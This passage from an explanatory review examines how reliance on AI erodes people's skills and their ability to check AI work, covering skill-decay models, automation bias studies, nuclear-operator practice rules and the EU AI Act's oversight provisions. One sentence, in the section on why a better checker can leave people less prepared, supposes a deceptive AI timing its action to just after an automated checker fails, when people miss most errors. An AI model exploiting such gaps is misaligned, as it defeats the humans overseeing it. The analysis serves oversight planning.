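Park and colleagues also fitted the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. This is a better test, because a model with three adjustable numbers won't automatically fit 102 scores. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation. But it presumably starts each country at its own first score, since it could not otherwise place Finland above Indonesia. Much of the close fit may therefore just reflect how slowly national averages change.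 Pupils also took these tests before they had ChatGPT, and Park and colleagues accept that they can't show that technology caused the declines.

Their most striking claim, which they describe as a hypothesis, is that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. In their equations, full skill remains stable until the AI matches the best human. The earlier collapse appears only in simulations, where random variation pushes people across the boundary into skill loss. By their measure, which divides an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts, GPT-4 had already passed 85% in 2023. In the same simulations, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is full skill.

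They also call the loss practically irreversible, and estimate that a population with no skill would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to recover half of it. Solving their equation gives about 92. Their estimate assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. At the rates they assume, the loss is therefore far from irreversible, though recovering half the skill would still take about four times as long as losing it.

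Krakauer, who distinguished tools like maps from tools like satellite navigation, also has a model with two stable states. A trained person's skill in this model collapses when the tool is available more than about 87% of the time, and returns only when availability drops below about 38%. Krakauer fitted the rate of forgetting to the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues, and found that mental skills go through half their eventual decline in about 48 days and physical ones in about 106. The fit uses the smooth summary trend rather than the uneven detailed results, so these half-lives look more precise than they are. Krakauer rates the evidence for the two stable states as only moderate and indirect.

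Researchers could test that part directly by making a tool steadily more available until people's unaided skill fell, then making it less available again. If Krakauer is right, skill should stay low long after availability has dropped below the level at which it was lost, rather than recovering along the same path. Huang and Vishnoi propose a similar check on their own model, in which people regularly do tasks without AI. The tasks are chosen at random because those people choose to do alone may be the easy ones. If early reliance on AI made no difference to the later skill of people who started out equally good, that would be evidence against their explanation. So far they have tried the procedure only on invented data.

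The Norwegian colonoscopy study came closest to such an experiment, but it found no clear loss among the experienced doctors, so there was no recovery to observe.

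## Whether people can still check AI's work

Someone who can no longer do a job well might still be useful if they could check an AI's work on it. That requires them to keep their verification capacity, which is their ability to detect a specified error in a piece of work without the usual automated check.

### When checking takes the same skill as doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. A computer can check a formal proof, and a rain gauge will show whether tomorrow's forecast was right. In these cases the checker needs little of the skill that produced the answer.

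To check a diagnosis or a set of accounts, people have to know what a good one should contain, especially to notice when something is missing. The Finnish accountants couldn't spot a missing step they didn't know about. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that superficial checks keep working while people lose the knowledge needed for deeper ones, so an organisation stays confident until a crisis reveals the loss.

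Another machine can sometimes do the checking, as when a program found the weakness in KataGo that professionals had missed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which capable AI models debated each other in front of a weaker judge who lacked some of their information. Debate could raise the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but in other settings the gains shrank or vanished. A second checker helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes, for example by relying on the same faulty reference material.

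### Automation bias

People who have the skill to find an error can still miss it because they rely too readily on a machine. According to Gan and Gan, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts were also susceptible to this automation bias, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

Margondai and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These radiologists presumably still knew how to read a mammogram, so practice without AI might not have protected them.

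*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports similar behaviour among hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with an AI system. Some had begun to defer to the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. One dosimetrist, who works out radiation doses, feared that if the system stopped for a week, the ground would give way "before we remember how to stand on our own". The hospital had little reason to notice, because faster planning let it treat more patients. Firsthand accounts like these can't show how much skill the staff had lost.

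Telling people to trust machines less would not solve the problem, because people also underuse good advice. In another experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists gave correct AI predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their results.

A better AI can make people less careful. In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, advises managers to aim for the best combined performance of person and AI, since that may not improve as the AI does.

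In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor explain a model they built with a third Dartmouth professor of how relying on AI could erode skill. People can safely stop checking an AI that is perfect, and they know to check one that is predictably bad. The problem arises when the AI is usually right, because employees can then save effort by passing on its work unread, while their employer bears most of the consequences of any mistakes. As they check less, they lose the skill to spot errors.

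The employer can pay people more to stay vigilant. But a better AI makes it more tempting not to check, so improving the AI can lower the employer's profits. Easier retraining can also backfire, because people expect to catch up later. These results are theoretical and depend on employees not bearing the losses from their own mistakes. A self-employed consultant would have more reason to keep checking.

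### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan show that an organisation might let skill go even if it pays for every mistake and foresees the loss. In their model, people look for a particular error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. People and the checker each contribute evidence, and the contributions add up:

total evidence = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution

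The 0.25 is what people can detect without special training. If people wrongly reject 5% of good work, then

chance of detecting an error = Φ(√(total evidence) − 1.645)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve.

Suppose a fairly weak checker contributes 2.25. Untrained people using it would detect about 47% of errors, and people with a skill of 5.12 would detect 87%. With a much better checker that contributes 16, the two groups would detect 99.1% and 99.9%. So while the checker works, the same skill adds about 39 percentage points with the weak checker and less than one with the better checker. Maintaining the skill costs the same in both cases, so an organisation that minimises its total costs will maintain less of it when it has the better checker.

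Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in their checkers:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

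These figures come from a model with invented settings, not from measurements of any real organisation. The figures for the first moment of failure are also the worst case, after the checker has worked for a long time. Averaged over all simulated failures, the organisation with the best checker initially detected about 28% of errors.

In the simulation, that organisation misses only 8.8% of errors in the long run, even though checkers are out of action a fifth of the time. The organisation with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. If every missed error does the same harm and errors are equally common at all times, the first organisation's choice leaves it better off.

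Errors may be more common when the checker fails, though. For example, a software change could disable the checker and introduce faults at the same time. Gan and Gan also consider people auditing an AI that may be trying to deceive them. The best time for such an AI to act would be just after the checker failed, when people miss 78.5% of errors, so the long-run average would understate the risk.

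An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm keeps even less skill. If it bears 30% of the harm and has the intermediate checker, it detects 23% of errors at the moment of failure instead of 50%.

The main result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, so an organisation would have reason to keep more skill as they improved. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, because they won't start to retrain until they notice.

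### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organisation could plan to retrain its staff when the checker fails, but they would still have to make decisions before the training took effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the failure. Staff must therefore make the first decision and the next three with the skill they already have:

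| Periods since the failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill if they start at 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Skill if they start at 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

There are three periods of loss between the first decision and the last, so

starting skill = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The fourth period doesn't count, because the training has begun to help by the fifth decision. The general rule is to divide the required skill by the surviving share once for each period of the delay except the last. The 10% loss is also hypothetical, and the simulation of the three organisations used 15%.

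The reserve can be smaller if people regain skill by checking manually during the failure, if trainees are about to qualify, or if outside experts can arrive quickly. The organisation might also be able to suspend the work, or it could tolerate more false alarms. If people were allowed to wrongly reject 20% of good work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker would detect 50.6% of errors at the moment of failure instead of 21.5%, but it would also hold up a lot of good work.

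An organisation planning a reserve has to know how many errors its staff can find unaided. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that people have otherwise verified, then testing staff with and without the checker. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases could distinguish a team that detects half the errors from one that detects 90%, but it couldn't reliably detect the skill lost in one period. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

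### What people say about their own checking

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. In that time, the share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. These are the shares who said they could check whether an answer was correct:

| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
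|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people dropped out while others joined. With so few people, the drop from 85.7% to 68.1% could easily be due to chance. Students also made up a larger share of the later groups, and there was no comparison group without AI.

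Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could check answers but didn't test whether they could. Lower confidence might mean that people had lost skill or become more realistic. They had reason to be less confident. On the hardest of four test problems in the third survey, 93.8% thought their solution was correct, but only 47.8% of answers were. The comparison is rough, because only people who had used ChatGPT were asked about their confidence, while the accuracy figure seems to cover everybody.

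### How nuclear operators keep in practice

Reactor operators rarely face a serious fault, so American regulators don't rely on ordinary work alone to keep them skilled. To keep an active licence, a power reactor operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to the online federal regulations (eCFR). This minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work.

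Gan and Gan explain that operators who fall short of the required 60 hours must work 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. All licensed operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. The simulator matters because an operator could work all 60 hours without ever dealing with a fault. The comparable rule for airline pilots counts only takeoffs and landings.

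Simulation can work well in other fields. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less clear whether exercises can reproduce the variety of cases people meet in ordinary work.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI copy the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect, not on hours. Regular periods without AI could provide both the practice and the test, as some doctors have proposed for colonoscopy. But if the software does help doctors find more adenomas, they will miss some during these periods that it would have helped them find. Using a simulator or old recordings for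 the practice and tests would avoid this, though it may be less realistic.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act also relies on competent people to oversee AI, but its rules on how they should stay competent are much less detailed than the reactor rules. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would still be competent if the automation were unavailable.

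Neither article applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
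| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so detailed minimum practice requirements would also have opponents. Requiring the same number of hours at a bank and a hospital would also make little sense. Technical standards could fill in the details for different fields, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

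Margondai and colleagues describe a more basic objection from a 2022 study of 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms. The study concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies ask, and that the policies may legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe. Margondai and colleagues recommend that rules set measurable standards, such as how many errors overseers detect and how they maintain their competence. An organisation could then fail to meet the standards even with a qualified person in every required post.

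### When losing the skill may be harmless

People who can't do long division without a calculator seem to manage well. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem solving, though schools presumably kept teaching arithmetic too. Krakauer notes that highly trained abacus users can keep a mental version of the abacus, so even constant use of a tool need not destroy the skill.

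There is also evidence that human checkers can make results worse. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI usually did better than people alone. But when the AI was better than the person, the pair did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. In one study of diagnosis, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If people overrule a machine that is usually right, keeping them as checkers could harm patients.

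Most of the 106 experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and their results varied widely. They mainly measured average performance, but a human checker may still be useful for catching rare failures. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes a system safer.

Losing a skill is probably harmless if the machine is more reliable than people in both ordinary and unusual cases, if somebody can tell when it has failed without using the lost skill, and if either a replacement is available in time or the work can wait. A shopkeeper with a broken calculator can borrow another one, and two calculators of different makes are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. A pilot whose instruments fail over the ocean can't wait for a replacement.

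The skill must also be one that people don't need for learning or discovering something else. A child who never learns what division means will struggle with algebra, even with a perfect calculator.

A society can keep a skill even if most people lose it. Most people can forget how to calculate a square root by hand as long as some still understand the method and can build and test the machines that use it. But if only a small group keeps a difficult skill, the group may struggle to pass it on, as in Henrich's model.
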